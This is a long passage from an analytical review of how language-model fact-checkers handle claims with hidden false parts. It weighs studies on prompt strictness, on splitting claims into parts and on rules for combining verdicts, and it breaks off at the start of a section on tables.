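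The argument assumes that false claims in ordinary datasets are false in their most prominent part. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, provide some support for this assumption. They had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning on claims from nine datasets and found that the model mostly matched each claim to a passage that directly stated or contradicted it. It combined several sentences much less often, although one dataset of news summaries required this about half the time. But the study dropped the 21% of examples where the model disagreed with the official label, which probably included many of the harder ones. Both researchers also worked on the study by Liu and colleagues, so this support isn't independent.

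### Building claims with a hidden error

Liu and colleagues took true claims about clinical trial reports from the NLI4CT dataset, about tables in computer science papers from SCITAB, and about charts from SciVer. For each claim, GPT-5-mini wrote three layers of true statements about the source. The first layer had five facts given directly in the source. The second had three statements, each combining at least two of those facts, and the third had three conclusions, each combining at least two statements from the second.

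GPT-5-mini then altered one statement in the second or third layer and wrote a false claim based on it, leaving the direct facts unchanged. One of the researchers checked the claims and kept 203 of 242 about trials, 200 of 230 about tables and 180 of 213 about charts.

One of the trials was for HER2-positive breast cancer, a type in which the tumour has too much of a growth protein called HER2. The trial accepted only Japanese women who had a tumour larger than 2 cm and had received no earlier treatment. GPT-5-mini first wrote a true statement that the trial was restricted to Japanese women, then changed it to say that women with such a tumour could enrol "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background". The altered claim still gives the type of cancer and the size of the tumour correctly, so a verifier that stops after confirming those two details will accept it.

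### Every model lost accuracy, but by very different amounts

The table gives the percentage of false claims that each model rejected, first for the datasets' ordinary false claims and then for the hard ones.

| Model | Clinical trials | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1 → 88.7 | 93.0 → 91.0 | 92.5 → 87.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.1 → 84.7 | 92.0 → 82.5 | 84.5 → 73.4 |
| o4-mini | 91.1 → 76.8 | 88.0 → 77.0 | 87.8 → 63.4 |
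| GPT-4o-mini | 85.1 → 73.4 | 81.0 → 67.0 | 59.2 → 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6 → 73.9 | 89.0 → 74.0 | 87.3 → 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6 → 82.3 | 91.5 → 83.5 | 90.6 → 76.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6 → 86.2 | 92.5 → 89.5 | 94.8 → 83.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.1 → 84.7 | 90.5 → 87.5 | 91.1 → 85.9 |

Some of these gaps could be due to chance. With 200 claims of each kind and a rejection rate near 90%, the standard error of a gap is √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200), or 3 percentage points. A single gap therefore has to exceed about six points to be distinguished from chance, and more when the rejection rates are lower. Seven of the 24 gaps are smaller than six points, including all three for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's average gap across the three datasets is 4.1 points, with a margin of error of about 3.2, so it is probably real but small.

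A model that checked only the salient constraint would accept nearly every hard claim, and even the widest gap is far smaller than this would produce. Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 60.6% of the hard claims about charts. If it used this shortcut on some of them and handled the rest as well as ordinary claims, it used the shortcut on about 31%. The same calculation gives 5% for GPT-5.4.

The smallest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, came closest to using a pure shortcut. When the researchers removed all randomness from its output, it rejected 86.5% of ordinary false claims about tables but only 27% of hard ones. The gap narrowed to 8 percentage points for the version with 32 billion parameters. At a high level of randomness, the small model showed no gap. On clinical trials, the large version still had a gap of 20 points.

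Liu and colleagues treat any drop in accuracy on the hard claims as a sign that a model uses the shortcut by default. But a verifier could examine every part and still lose accuracy because the less prominent parts are harder to judge. The drop shows that models don't apply the every-part standard perfectly, but not whether they skipped the false part or checked it and got it wrong.

The researchers also had a language model read the verifiers' written reasoning on clinical trials and score, from 0 to 100, how thoroughly it covered the parts of each claim. For three models, correct rejections of hard claims scored about 92 on average, while mistaken acceptances scored between 64 and 71. This gap suggests that the verifiers skipped parts when they wrongly accepted claims, but mistaken acceptances would score low partly by definition, because two of the four scoring criteria give low marks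 for accepting a claim on partial grounds. The scores also agreed only moderately with a human reader's (correlation 0.47).

### Supplying the facts, then the connections

The researchers gave models GPT-5-mini's true statements along with the source to test whether the models had overlooked the relevant facts or failed to connect them. Adding the five direct facts left the rejection rate for hard claims level for trials, raised it slightly for tables and lowered it for charts. Adding the statements that combine facts raised the rate for all three. With the conclusions as well, models rejected nearly every hard claim about trials and tables, but on charts they only returned to their original rate.

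Liu and colleagues conclude that models have the facts but can't combine them. The result counts against the idea that the deciding fact merely gets lost in a long document, since a short list of facts should then have helped. But GPT-5-mini wrote that list before it wrote the false claim, and it was told to choose facts related to the true claim. The list for the breast cancer trial happens to include the rule about Japanese women, but other lists may have left out the fact that exposed the error.

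The later additions have the opposite problem. Each hard claim was made by altering one of the combined statements or conclusions, so when a model receives all the originals, one of them almost directly contradicts the claim. For the breast cancer trial, that original says eligibility is restricted to Japanese women. Comparing a claim with its near-opposite is much easier than checking it against a source, so the additions would make the task easier whether or not combining facts was what made it hard. A fairer test would supply only the facts needed to refute each claim and leave the model to combine them.

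### Stricter prompts also reject more true claims

If models use a shortcut by default, an instruction to check every part should help. Liu and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3.0 Flash. In a strict prompt, they told the model to accept a claim only if the evidence explicitly supported all its parts. In a lenient prompt, they told it not to reject a claim merely because evidence was missing. Two further prompts combined these rules with an instruction to list the parts first.

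The strict prompts made the model reject more of the hard claims, but also more true ones. Even with the strictest prompt, it caught a smaller share of hard claims than of ordinary false ones. On a plot of the share of true claims accepted against the share of false claims accepted, the results for the different prompts lay along one smooth curve. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its normal prompt, lay on the same curve, near the strict end. A verifier moves along such a curve as it becomes more or less cautious, but it would move to a higher curve if it got better at telling true claims from false ones.

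The results for charts show what caution costs.

| Model | True claims accepted | Hard false claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 78.4% | 26.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 75.6% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 12.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 16.9% |

Given 100 true claims and 100 hard false ones, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would each judge about 136 correctly. Claude accepts far fewer of the false claims, but it also rejects nearly half of the true ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this caution to safety training, but they didn't test that explanation. GPT-5.4 has small gaps, but it also rejects many true claims about charts. On clinical trials, it accepted 80.2% of true claims.

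Training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on claims of this kind had much the same effect as strict prompting. One version learned by imitating worked examples and another by being rewarded for correct answers. Both came to reject more claims in general, but their reasoning did not improve.

Other tests have found verifiers that are too strict. In an experiment by Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues, Qwen3 answered "not enough evidence" for 63.9% of scientific and clinical claims, although this was the right answer for only 50.4%. A small verifier that Rao and Callison-Burch trained rejected a true claim about the "1,000 genomes project" because the evidence didn't mention the number, which was only part of the project's name. In *FinVerBench* (2026), a test of whether models can find errors in financial statements, models given a checklist prompt severely over-flagged in nine of fourteen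 runs. One model flagged every correct statement with this prompt and two others.

### Is there really only one curve?

Liu and colleagues' figures show that models differ in their ability to tell true claims from false ones, although the team infers that this ability is the same and that models differ mainly in caution. On charts, GPT-5-mini accepted slightly more true claims than Gemini 3.0 Flash and 13 points fewer hard false ones, though it may have had an advantage because it also wrote the hard claims. But on clinical trials, GPT-5.4 accepted 80.2% of true claims and 11.3% of hard false ones, while the older GPT-4o-mini accepted 71.3% and 26.6%. Caution alone can't explain these differences, because a more cautious model would accept fewer true claims as well as fewer false ones.

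A better prompt may also help a model detect more errors without raising more false alarms. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models notice errors in a chain of reasoning, including missing steps. With a general prompt, they detected 31% of the missing steps. With a prompt that described the types of error to look for, they detected 79%, and the false alarm rate on sound chains stayed at 20%. A prompt aimed specifically at missing steps raised detection to 90%, but it also raised the false alarm rate to 50%.

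Missing steps in an argument differ from false parts in a claim, and the wording had little effect on how well the models detected contradictions, which are closer to what a verifier has to detect. The result still weakens the conclusion that instructions can only make a verifier stricter or more lenient. In their prompts, Liu and colleagues told the model how to decide but not what kinds of error to expect. For example, they could have warned it about claims that extend a finding to a wider group, as the breast cancer claim does.

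Prompts that simply ask for more care seem to help less. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewed scientific manuscripts containing planted errors. A prompt that emphasised verification raised the share of errors they detected from 12.1% to 22.2%.

### Did the machine-written claims create the problem?

A language model wrote all the hard claims, so the gap might come from how they were written and labelled rather than from where the error lies. Liu and colleagues tested two versions of this objection. They rewrote 50 ordinary false claims from each dataset in a longer, more formal style. Models rejected the rewritten claims about as often as the originals, so length and formality alone don't explain the gap.

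They also had Gemini 3.0 Flash reword 50 of the hard claims from each dataset, to see whether GPT-5-mini had an advantage on claims written in its own style. Compared with the reworded claims, GPT-5-mini did equally well on its own wording for trials, 8 points better for tables, and 12 points worse for charts. The samples are too small to rule out a moderate effect, but the results don't suggest a consistent one. Rewording also doesn't change the error in each claim, which a language model chose.

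That may have made the claims harder. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that language models catch fewer wrong answers when a stronger model wrote them. Strong models tend to stay consistent with an early mistake, whereas weak ones contradict themselves, which makes the error easier to spot. A person adding a false detail to a true report might leave more obvious signs of the change, although a propagandist could also use a strong model.

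The labels are a more serious concern. One person judged all the claims and could see which statement GPT-5-mini had altered. HoVer's annotators sometimes disagreed about compound claims even without such a hint. If 5% of the hard claims were acceptable to a careful reader, that alone could account for most of GPT-5.4's gap, but it would explain little of Gemini's 27-point drop on charts.

One of the study's examples has a doubtful label. A table compares methods of directing an image model's attention in three settings, and the altered conclusion is that models using a method called TVmax "consistently achieve the highest accuracy across all attention settings." A TVmax model comes first in two of the settings, and the third has no TVmax model. The every-part standard would reject the conclusion because nothing supports it for the third setting. But by the study's definition, a hard claim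 must have a part that the evidence contradicts, and the table doesn't contradict this conclusion.

The breast cancer example has a different flaw. The instructions to GPT-5-mini required errors that a reader could detect only by combining several pieces of evidence, but the rule that only Japanese women can take part is enough to refute this claim. If many of the claims are like this, the gap measures how often models overlook a detail rather than how badly they combine facts.

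The chart scores may also include claims that should have been excluded. On trials and tables, the published percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 203 and 200, the sizes of the checked sets. On charts, most of the percentages can't come from the 180 checked claims, and six of the eight fit 213, the number before checking. If the scores include the 33 claims that the researcher had thrown out as ambiguous or accidentally true, a verifier that accepted all of them would lose about 13 points, which is half of Gemini's drop. The mismatch could have another cause, but it makes the chart results, which show the largest gaps, the least certain.

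The models also accepted true claims with this more complex structure more often than ordinary true claims. Some of the extra acceptances may therefore come from a general tendency to accept claims that interpret the evidence, whether or not they are true.

Claims that people wrote and labelled provide a partial check. WiCE contains Wikipedia sentences, many of them only partly supported by their sources. The best model that Kamoi and colleagues trained judged whether a sentence was fully supported with 79.1% accuracy, compared with 92% for people on a sample of 50. Always answering "not fully supported" would have been right about 67% of the time. Mixed claims are therefore hard even when people wrote them, at least for models from 2023, but these figures don't show how often the model accepted unsupported claims rather than rejecting supported ones.

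### Similar failures in other tasks

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment, but several studies of related tasks find that models miss minor errors in otherwise good material. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) planted single errors in good answers and had language models grade them. In one set-up, the grader missed 41 of 74 wrong numbers, even when errors it noticed only in its written explanation were counted as caught. In law, *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that models accept citations that name the right case but the wrong page.

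*CANDY* (2025) is closer to fact-checking, since it tested models on Chinese misinformation. It examined 362 errors in which the model's explanation was inconsistent with the context, and attributed over 60% of them to misread qualifiers, negations and similar cues. Such words are easy to miss when the names and events in a claim all match the evidence. The verifier that in 2019 accepted conjunctions with a false part probably failed in a similar way.

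Graders can also be too lenient when no false part is hidden among true ones. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), language models judged feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. They recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. This suggests that a general tendency to agree contributes to the failures, alongside any tendency to check only the main point.

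People make this mistake too. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. The false name passes because the question presupposes it and is about the number of animals. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes clear parallels in language models, and *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) studies this kind of error in them. An attacker could exploit it by putting the false detail in a description, such as "the Lisbon-born author of *Tin Harbour*", and a true one in the main statement.

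### Burying a falsehood in a longer text

A false statement can also pass because a verifier has time to check only some of what a text asserts. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how quickly this becomes a problem. Suppose a text makes n claims, of which f are false, and a perfect checker picks b of them at random. The text passes if the checker happens to pick only true ones:

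chance of passing = (ways to choose b claims from the n − f true ones) ÷ (ways to choose b claims from all n)

If a text has 10 claims, 2 of them false, and a checker picks 5 at random, the chance that it misses both false claims is 56 ÷ 252, or 22%. If the author adds 70 true claims and the checker still picks 5, the chance rises to 88%. Bańka and Chudziak got almost the same figures in a simulation with texts assembled from claims in FEVER and FEVEROUS, a related dataset that includes tables. They used the datasets' labels in place of a verifier, so their simulation doesn't include the errors a real verifier would make.

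Passing the check is also weaker evidence that a text is free of errors when the text is longer. If half of all texts contain no false claims and the other half contain two, and the checker examines 5 claims per text, 82% of the 10-claim texts that pass are free of errors, but only 53% of the 80-claim texts are. To keep the figure at 80% or more, the checker would have to examine 5 claims in a 10-claim text and 40 in an 80-claim text.

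These figures assume that the checker chooses a part at random. Salient-constraint checking is in effect a single check of the most prominent part, which an attacker can predict. If a claim has one true part and one false part, a random check would find the error half the time, but a salient-constraint check would never find it if the attacker made the true part the most prominent.

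## Does splitting a claim into parts solve the problem?

According to Liu and colleagues, verifiers tend to accept a claim when the evidence supports its most prominent part. Decomposition addresses this by splitting the claim and checking every part, so that the less prominent ones aren't overlooked. It helps in some tests, but strong verifiers often do better when they judge the whole claim at once.

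### One claim in five steps

Most systems that split claims follow much the same steps. One claim they could split is "The author of *Tin Harbour* was born in Norway and published the book before she turned thirty."

1. A language model splits the claim into "The author of *Tin Harbour* was born in Norway" and "She published the book before she turned thirty."
2. The model restores the missing references, so that the part about her age becomes "The author of *Tin Harbour* published *Tin Harbour* before she turned thirty." Otherwise, "she" and "the book" could mean any novelist and any novel.
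3. The verifier searches for evidence on each part separately. For the birthplace, it needs to learn from the novel's page that Inger Holt wrote it, and then find Bergen on her page. For her age, it needs the years 1979 and 1951.
4. An entailment model or a language model judges each part against the evidence found for it. Here it should find both parts supported.
5. An aggregation rule combines the verdicts. Kleene's rule gives "supported".

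If the claim said "Portugal" instead, the program could also report that the birthplace was the part that failed. A human fact-checker would find that useful even if splitting made the verdicts no more accurate.

Language models usually split ordinary sentences much as people do. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced the same number of parts for 211 of 277 sentences. ChatGPT produced more for 48 and fewer for 18. In *VETSCORE* (2026), Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues checked how a language model had split 120 passages of veterinary advice and found problems in 11. Five splits slightly changed the meaning, three were incomplete, two left a reference unresolved and one produced an uninformative part. But neither study used claims that describe people without naming them, as HoVer's longer claims do.

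### Claims as programs and as logic

ProgramFC, the system that Pan and colleagues built, deals with unnamed people by turning the claim into a small program. Codex writes the program after seeing 20 examples. For the claim that James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* were both born in Canada, the program has four steps:

1. Verify that James Cameron was born in Canada, and store the result as fact 1.
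2. Ask who directed *Interstellar*, and store the answer.
3. Insert that answer into "… was born in Canada", verify the sentence, and store the result as fact 2.
4. Return "true" if fact 1 and fact 2 are both true, and "false" otherwise.

The answer at step 2 is Christopher Nolan, who was born in London, so fact 2 and the claim are both false. FLAN-T5 answers the questions and verifies the sentences. The last step is ordinary logic, which can also use "or" and "not". When Codex writes several programs for the same claim, the system takes a majority vote.

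With five programs and gold evidence, ProgramFC raised FLAN-T5's macro-F1 on HoVer by 2.0 points at two hops, 2.8 at three and 8.7 at four. Some of the four-hop gain may come from adding Codex, which scored 63.5 when it judged the whole claim itself, compared with 66.8 for ProgramFC. When ProgramFC had to search for its evidence, its four-hop gain over FLAN-T5 fell to 2.3 points.

*Explainable Claim Verification via Knowledge-Grounded Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang and Shu, 2023) translates claims into logic instead. Its system, FOLK, has GPT-3.5 write each part of a claim as a predicate, a relation followed by the things it relates. One HoVer claim is that Lubabalo Kondlo, a South African draughts player, won silver at the 2012 SportAccord World Mind Games, an event inaugurated in Beijing in July 2011. GPT-3.5 wrote the predicate "Won(Lubabalo Kondlo, a silver medal)" and another,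 "Inaugurated", that linked the games to July 2011 and Beijing.

The model then wrote a question for each predicate, and the system took the answers from Google's top result. The answers confirmed the medal but gave the inauguration date as December 2011. One predicate was therefore false, and GPT-3.5 correctly concluded that the claim was not supported. But it changed the date to December 2012 in its explanation for readers.

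The medal predicate also leaves out the event, so a silver medal from any competition would satisfy it. FOLK avoided this error only because its question mentioned the 2012 games.

ProgramFC scored 71.0 on two-hop claims and FOLK scored 66.3, but on four-hop claims FOLK scored 60.4 and ProgramFC 52.9. Wang and Shu used only 100 claims from each dataset, so gaps of this size could be due to chance. GPT-3.5, with no search and no splitting, scored 55.9 on four-hop claims, also higher than ProgramFC.

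### How to combine the verdicts

Suppose a claim has five parts and a verifier judges each part correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. A strict "and" rule, which accepts the claim only if every part passes, will wrongly reject 41% of completely true claims (1 − 0.9⁵). More lenient rules reject fewer true claims but accept more false ones.

| Accept the claim if the verifier finds support for | True claims wrongly rejected | Claims with one false part wrongly accepted |
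|---|---|---|
| all five parts | 41% | 7% |
| at least four parts | 8% | 69% |
| at least three parts | 1% | 95% |

Errors are often not independent in practice. If the search finds a page about a different Inger Holt, the verifier may misjudge every part about her. In the extreme case, where the verifier gets either all five parts right or all five wrong, a strict "and" rejects only 10% of true claims.

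A verifier can also report the share of parts that passed. A claim with four true parts and one false part then scores 80%, even if the false part is the accusation that matters. An attacker can raise the score to 90% by adding five more true parts. This score is more useful for tasks such as comparing how many errors two chatbots make in long answers. A strict "and" is better for deciding whether a claim may stand as written, if the verifier rarely misjudges a part. Kleene's rule is better when a person can follow up on what the verifier leaves undecided.

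Some systems combine the parts' scores using the harmonic mean, an average that low scores pull down sharply. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) uses it because taking the lowest score would let a single verifier error cause the whole claim to be rejected. The verifiers score each part from 0 to 1, and the system accepts the claim if the harmonic mean is above 0.5. If four parts score 0.9 and one scores 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.35 and the system rejects the claim, but if the weak part scores 0.4, the mean is 0.72 and the system accepts it.

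This protection weakens as the text gets longer. If one part scores 0.1 and the rest score 0.9, the harmonic mean is above 0.5 when the text has more than ten parts, and it reaches 0.71 with 30 parts. A rule that works for single sentences can therefore miss a false statement in a long answer.

Kartáč and colleagues weight each part by the harm it could do if it were wrong. A language model rates the harm h from 1 to 5, and the score is

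1 − (sum of h^2.426 over the unsupported parts) ÷ (sum of h^2.426 over all parts)

If an answer gives an unsupported drug dose, rated 5 for harm, and four supported statements, each rated 2, its weighted score is 30%, compared with 80% for a plain average. But weighting didn't bring these percentages closer to scores based on veterinary experts' judgements. With Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, the correlation for single passages was 0.76 with harm ratings and 0.77 without them. The ratings did help when the researchers added up the unsupported harm instead of expressing it as a share, raising the correlation from 0.67 to 0.74.

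### Stronger verifiers have less to gain

Splitting may also hurt a good verifier because a strict "and" accepts a claim only if every part passes. If a verifier judges 80% of true claims correctly when it reads them whole, it must judge each of five parts correctly about 96% of the time to do as well after splitting. Single parts are easier to judge, but they may not be easy enough for the verifier to reach 96%.

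Hu and colleagues compared two verifiers, AlignScore and the much stronger MiniCheck, on sentences from WiCE, using three prompts to split the sentences. FActScore's prompt is meant to produce the smallest possible facts, VeriScore's is meant to produce only facts that someone could check, and the third comes from WiCE. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on supported claims and accuracy on unsupported claims, so guessing scores 50%.

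| | Whole sentence | VeriScore | WiCE | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of parts | 1 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |

All three ways of splitting lowered MiniCheck's score, by 3 to 9 points, while two of them slightly raised AlignScore's. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting mainly benefits weak verifiers, but AlignScore was barely better than guessing. The method of splitting also mattered. On chatbot answers from the FELM dataset, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% without splitting, 67.3% with VeriScore and 57.9% with FActScore.

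*MiniCheck* (2024) had already reached a similar conclusion. Splitting claims and requiring every part to be supported left GPT-4's performance almost unchanged and produced mixed results for smaller verifiers. Because splitting also multiplied the cost by two to four, the paper advised against it until it clearly improved accuracy.

Splitting claims can have opposite effects on HoVer. *Reasoning-CV* (Zheng and Lee, 2025) tested MiniCheck on HoVer with gold evidence, so a failed search can't explain the results. The table compares these results with ProgramFC's.

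| | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5, whole claim | 73.7 | 65.7 | 58.1 |
| FLAN-T5 within ProgramFC | 75.7 | 68.5 | 66.8 |
| MiniCheck, whole claim | 82.6 | 71.7 | 67.0 |
| MiniCheck, split claim | 78.4 | 61.7 | 53.1 |

The difference in verifier strength may explain some of this contrast, but probably not all of it, because splitting left MiniCheck well behind FLAN-T5 at four hops. The way the systems split claims is a likelier cause. ProgramFC stores the name it finds in one step and uses it in the next. Zheng and Lee describe the usual method as producing independent parts, so a part about "the coach" may not indicate who the coach is. Four-hop claims contain more of these unnamed people, which would explain why MiniCheck lost 4 points at two hops and 14 at four.

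### How small should the parts be?

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, argue that the best size for each part depends on the verifier. They measure size by "atomicity", the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in a part, and a verifier's confidence by the gap between the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, one verifier was most confident about single facts (atomicity 0) and another about parts with four facts (atomicity 2).

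The team then trained a small model to decide whether to split each part again, rewarding the model when splitting made the verifier more confident. On two- and four-fact claims from Perplexity's chatbot, this method raised accuracy by an average of 12 points compared with four fixed ways of splitting.

On claims from ChatGPT, Lu and colleagues report greater confidence but negligible gains in accuracy. In their detailed results, however, their method was at least 8 points less accurate than each of the four alternatives on four-fact claims in every set-up.

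The mix of true and false claims may explain both results. In one set-up, all four alternatives scored exactly 83.5% on the four-fact ChatGPT claims, and three of them scored exactly 39.2% on the Perplexity ones. A verifier that rejected every claim would get these scores if those were the percentages of false claims in each set. A strict "and" over many parts tends to reject almost everything. If so, a method that rejected fewer claims would gain accuracy on Perplexity's mostly true claims and lose it on ChatGPT's mostly false ones, even if it were no better at distinguishing true claims from false ones.

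Magomere and colleagues found a more serious problem when they ran Lu and colleagues' method on long answers from Microsoft's Bing Chat. The method split each answer, about 350 tokens long, into only 1.7 parts on average. It accepted 93.7% of the supported answers but rejected only 8.0% of the unsupported ones. Magomere and colleagues explain that unsupported answers usually mix true and false statements. If the method leaves such an answer nearly whole, the search is less likely to find the evidence against the false statement, and the verifier accepts the answer because much of it is supported, which is the problem splitting was meant to solve.

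An F1 score can hide this failure. Magomere and colleagues report 67.6 for Lu and colleagues' method, which rejected only 8% of the unsupported answers, and 59.2 for their own, which rejected 50% of them and accepted 61.1% of the supported ones. They call the measure macro-F1, but a method with 8% recall on one label can't have a macro-F1 above 56. The published figures probably cover only the "supported" label, which favours a verifier that accepts nearly everything.

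Splitting too finely doesn't work either. FActScore's prompt produced about 73 parts per Bing Chat answer, and balanced accuracy was 50.2%, no better than guessing. Some of the parts it produces are trivial, such as a statement that 12 February 2025 is a date. Zheng and Lee give a similar example, in which GPT-4o split the false claim that Cristiano Ronaldo and his team lost all their international matches. One of the two parts was "Cristiano Ronaldo has a team." If every part must be supported, this true part doesn't change the verdict, but averaging the two parts would rate the claim 50% supported.

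Magomere and colleagues also tried rewarding a model only for splits that led the verifier to the right verdict. The model learned to make fewer parts, 3.4 per FELM answer instead of 5.1, and its F1 on that dataset fell from 68.6 to 64.9. They got better results across all their tests by also rewarding parts that were complete, clear and faithful to the original.

### Does each part have its own evidence?

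Akhter and colleagues argue that splitting helps only when each part has evidence specific to it and a reliable verdict. They tested this on their 399 Twitter rumours from five breaking news events. GPT-3.5 split the rumours into 1,169 parts, which the team checked by hand. Three doctoral students then used news articles from around the time of the event to label each part true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences that justified the label.

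The researchers left out the claims officially labelled "unverified", about three in ten. They gave Qwen3-14B each remaining claim in several forms and asked whether it was true or false. In the table, "gold verdicts" are the students' labels for the parts. "Repeated" evidence means that every part came with all the evidence for the whole claim, and "matched" evidence means that each part came only with the sentences marked for it.

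| What the model received with the claim | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All the evidence, no splitting | 0.564 | 0.607 |
| Parts with repeated evidence | 0.581 | 0.626 |
| Parts with repeated evidence and gold verdicts | 0.587 | 0.612 |
| Parts with matched evidence | 0.549 | 0.622 |
| Parts with matched evidence and gold verdicts | 0.627 | 0.656 |

Splitting clearly improved results only when matched evidence was combined with gold verdicts, where it corrected about twice as many errors as it introduced. Gold verdicts with repeated evidence raised macro-F1 by 0.023 over no splitting, which could be chance. Matched evidence without gold verdicts scored lower than no splitting on macro-F1 but slightly higher on balanced accuracy, so it isn't clear that it did any harm.

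The other two datasets had no labels or matched evidence for the parts, so the model received only the parts, with the same evidence repeated for each. On 1,181 claims from MMM-Fact, a collection of fact-checked claims on many topics, splitting reduced macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. It introduced about 20 times as many errors as it corrected. These claims had only about two parts each, so splitting too finely didn't cause the drop. On 163 claims about COVID-19, macro-F1 fell from 0.737 to 0.725, which could be due to chance.

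A live verifier has no students to match evidence to parts, so searching for each part separately is meant to do that job. Hu and colleagues' system searched this way, but splitting still made MiniCheck worse on WiCE. A separate search can return the wrong page, or a page about the right person that doesn't mention the fact in question.

### Right about the parts, wrong about the whole

A macro-F1 of 0.627 is low, given that the verdicts on the parts were correct. Always answering "true" would score about 0.41. If a claim were just a list of parts, knowing which were true should be nearly enough to judge the whole claim.

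Some of the remaining errors result from how Akhter and colleagues built the test. The verdicts on whole claims came from an older dataset, while the students judged the parts using only articles from around the time of the event. Those articles may not have contradicted any part of a rumour that later proved false. The students also labelled 34% of all parts "unverified", but the model had to call each claim true or false. If a claim had one true part and one unverified part, Kleene's rule would leave the verdict open, so the model had to guess.

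Akhter and colleagues also had Qwen3 read the verdicts on the parts along with the evidence and give an overall verdict, so it could ignore the verdicts on the parts. They left a comparison with fixed rules to future work, so their results don't show how a strict "and" would have performed. Some claims may also mislead even though all their parts are true, and no rule for combining verdicts can correct that.

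The researchers then replaced the gold verdicts with ones predicted by Qwen3 or by a graph neural network, which represents tweets and articles as a network of connected texts. With matched evidence, the final macro-F1 was 0.596 using Qwen3's verdicts and 0.584 using the graph neural network's. With repeated evidence, the scores fell to 0.434 and 0.442, far below the score without splitting. The model can probably detect a wrong verdict on a part more easily with matched evidence than when the same block of text follows every part.

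Abstaining on a part might do less harm than a confident mistake, as Akhter and colleagues conclude. A plausible reason is that an abstention leaves the model to rely on the evidence, whereas a wrong "false" can lead it to reject a true claim. Qwen3 labelled 58 of 240 test parts false and was right about only 16 of them. The network, which abstained far more often, labelled 13 parts false and was right about 2. The network's macro-F1 was 11 points lower than Qwen3's on the parts but only about one point lower on whole claims, and its abstentions could explain why the gap was smaller there.

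The evidence for this conclusion is weak, however. The bolder model still scored slightly higher on whole claims, and the network's results varied so much between runs that the two can't be reliably ranked. The counts also imply that 51 of the 240 test parts were false, but by the dataset's figures only about 21 were. The larger number matches the share of whole claims that are false, so the researchers may have scored each part against the label of its whole claim. In that case, many of the "false" parts that the models seemed to miss were actually true.

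### What the parts leave out

Splitting can also lose the relation between the parts. The table shows how this can happen in four invented claims.

| Claim | Parts after a careless split | What the parts leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Holt moved to Lisbon after publishing *Tin Harbour*. | Holt moved to Lisbon. Holt published *Tin Harbour*. | the order of events |
| The library closed because the mayor cut its budget. | The library closed. The mayor cut its budget. | the cause |
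| Holt's second novel outsold *Tin Harbour*. | Holt's second novel sold copies. *Tin Harbour* sold copies. | the comparison |
| A Norwegian novelist won the prize and later gave it back. | A Norwegian novelist won the prize. A Norwegian novelist gave the prize back. | that it was the same person |

In each case, both parts can be true even though the claim is false. A verifier that judged every part correctly and required all of them to be true would still accept the claim. An attacker who expects a verifier to split claims could therefore put the falsehood in a word such as "because" or "after".

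Hu and colleagues found missing relations of this kind when they examined claims that a verifier had judged correctly whole but wrongly after splitting. VeriScore's prompt tended to leave out context, while FActScore's tended to produce too many parts. Neither prompt correctly split a passage about the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, which says that the aircraft's success will depend on its performance in combat, among other factors. FActScore's output included "One factor is its performance in combat situations," without saying what it was a factor in. VeriScore's left out the sentence about success.

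One remedy is to treat the relation as a separate part. For the claim about Lisbon, the verifier would then also check that Holt's move came after the book. Magomere and colleagues have their model identify relations such as cause, time, comparison and negation before it writes the parts, so that it can preserve those relations. They judged the benefit of this step only from examples, and they didn't test their system on multi-hop claims.

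Another remedy is to have a model check the split before the verifier uses it. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o look for errors in each split and revise it. GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on FELM rose from 57.9% to 67.0% with FActScore's prompt and from 67.3% to 68.3% with VeriScore's. Both revised versions did slightly better than no splitting (65.3%).

Zheng and Lee avoid the problem by leaving the claim in one piece. They noticed that GPT-4o, when told to reason step by step, already checks each key fact in turn. Because the claim stays whole, it remains clear who "the coach" is and what happened first. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reason this way, and it scored 86.0 on two-hop HoVer claims and 83.0 on four-hop claims with gold evidence. Its training data included about 18,000 HoVer claims, so it may do less well on other kinds of claims. An instruction alone may not be enough.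 When Liu and colleagues prompted a model to list the parts first, it became stricter but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

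## Why do numbers, comparisons and tables defeat verifiers trained on text?

Splitting a claim into parts doesn't help when a single part is hard to verify by itself. "Inger Holt's three novels sold 121,000 copies" states one fact, but a source may list only the sales of each book, so the verifier has to add them up. Suppose the evidence about this imaginary novelist is the following table.

| Novel | Year | Copies sold (thousands) |
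|---|---|---|
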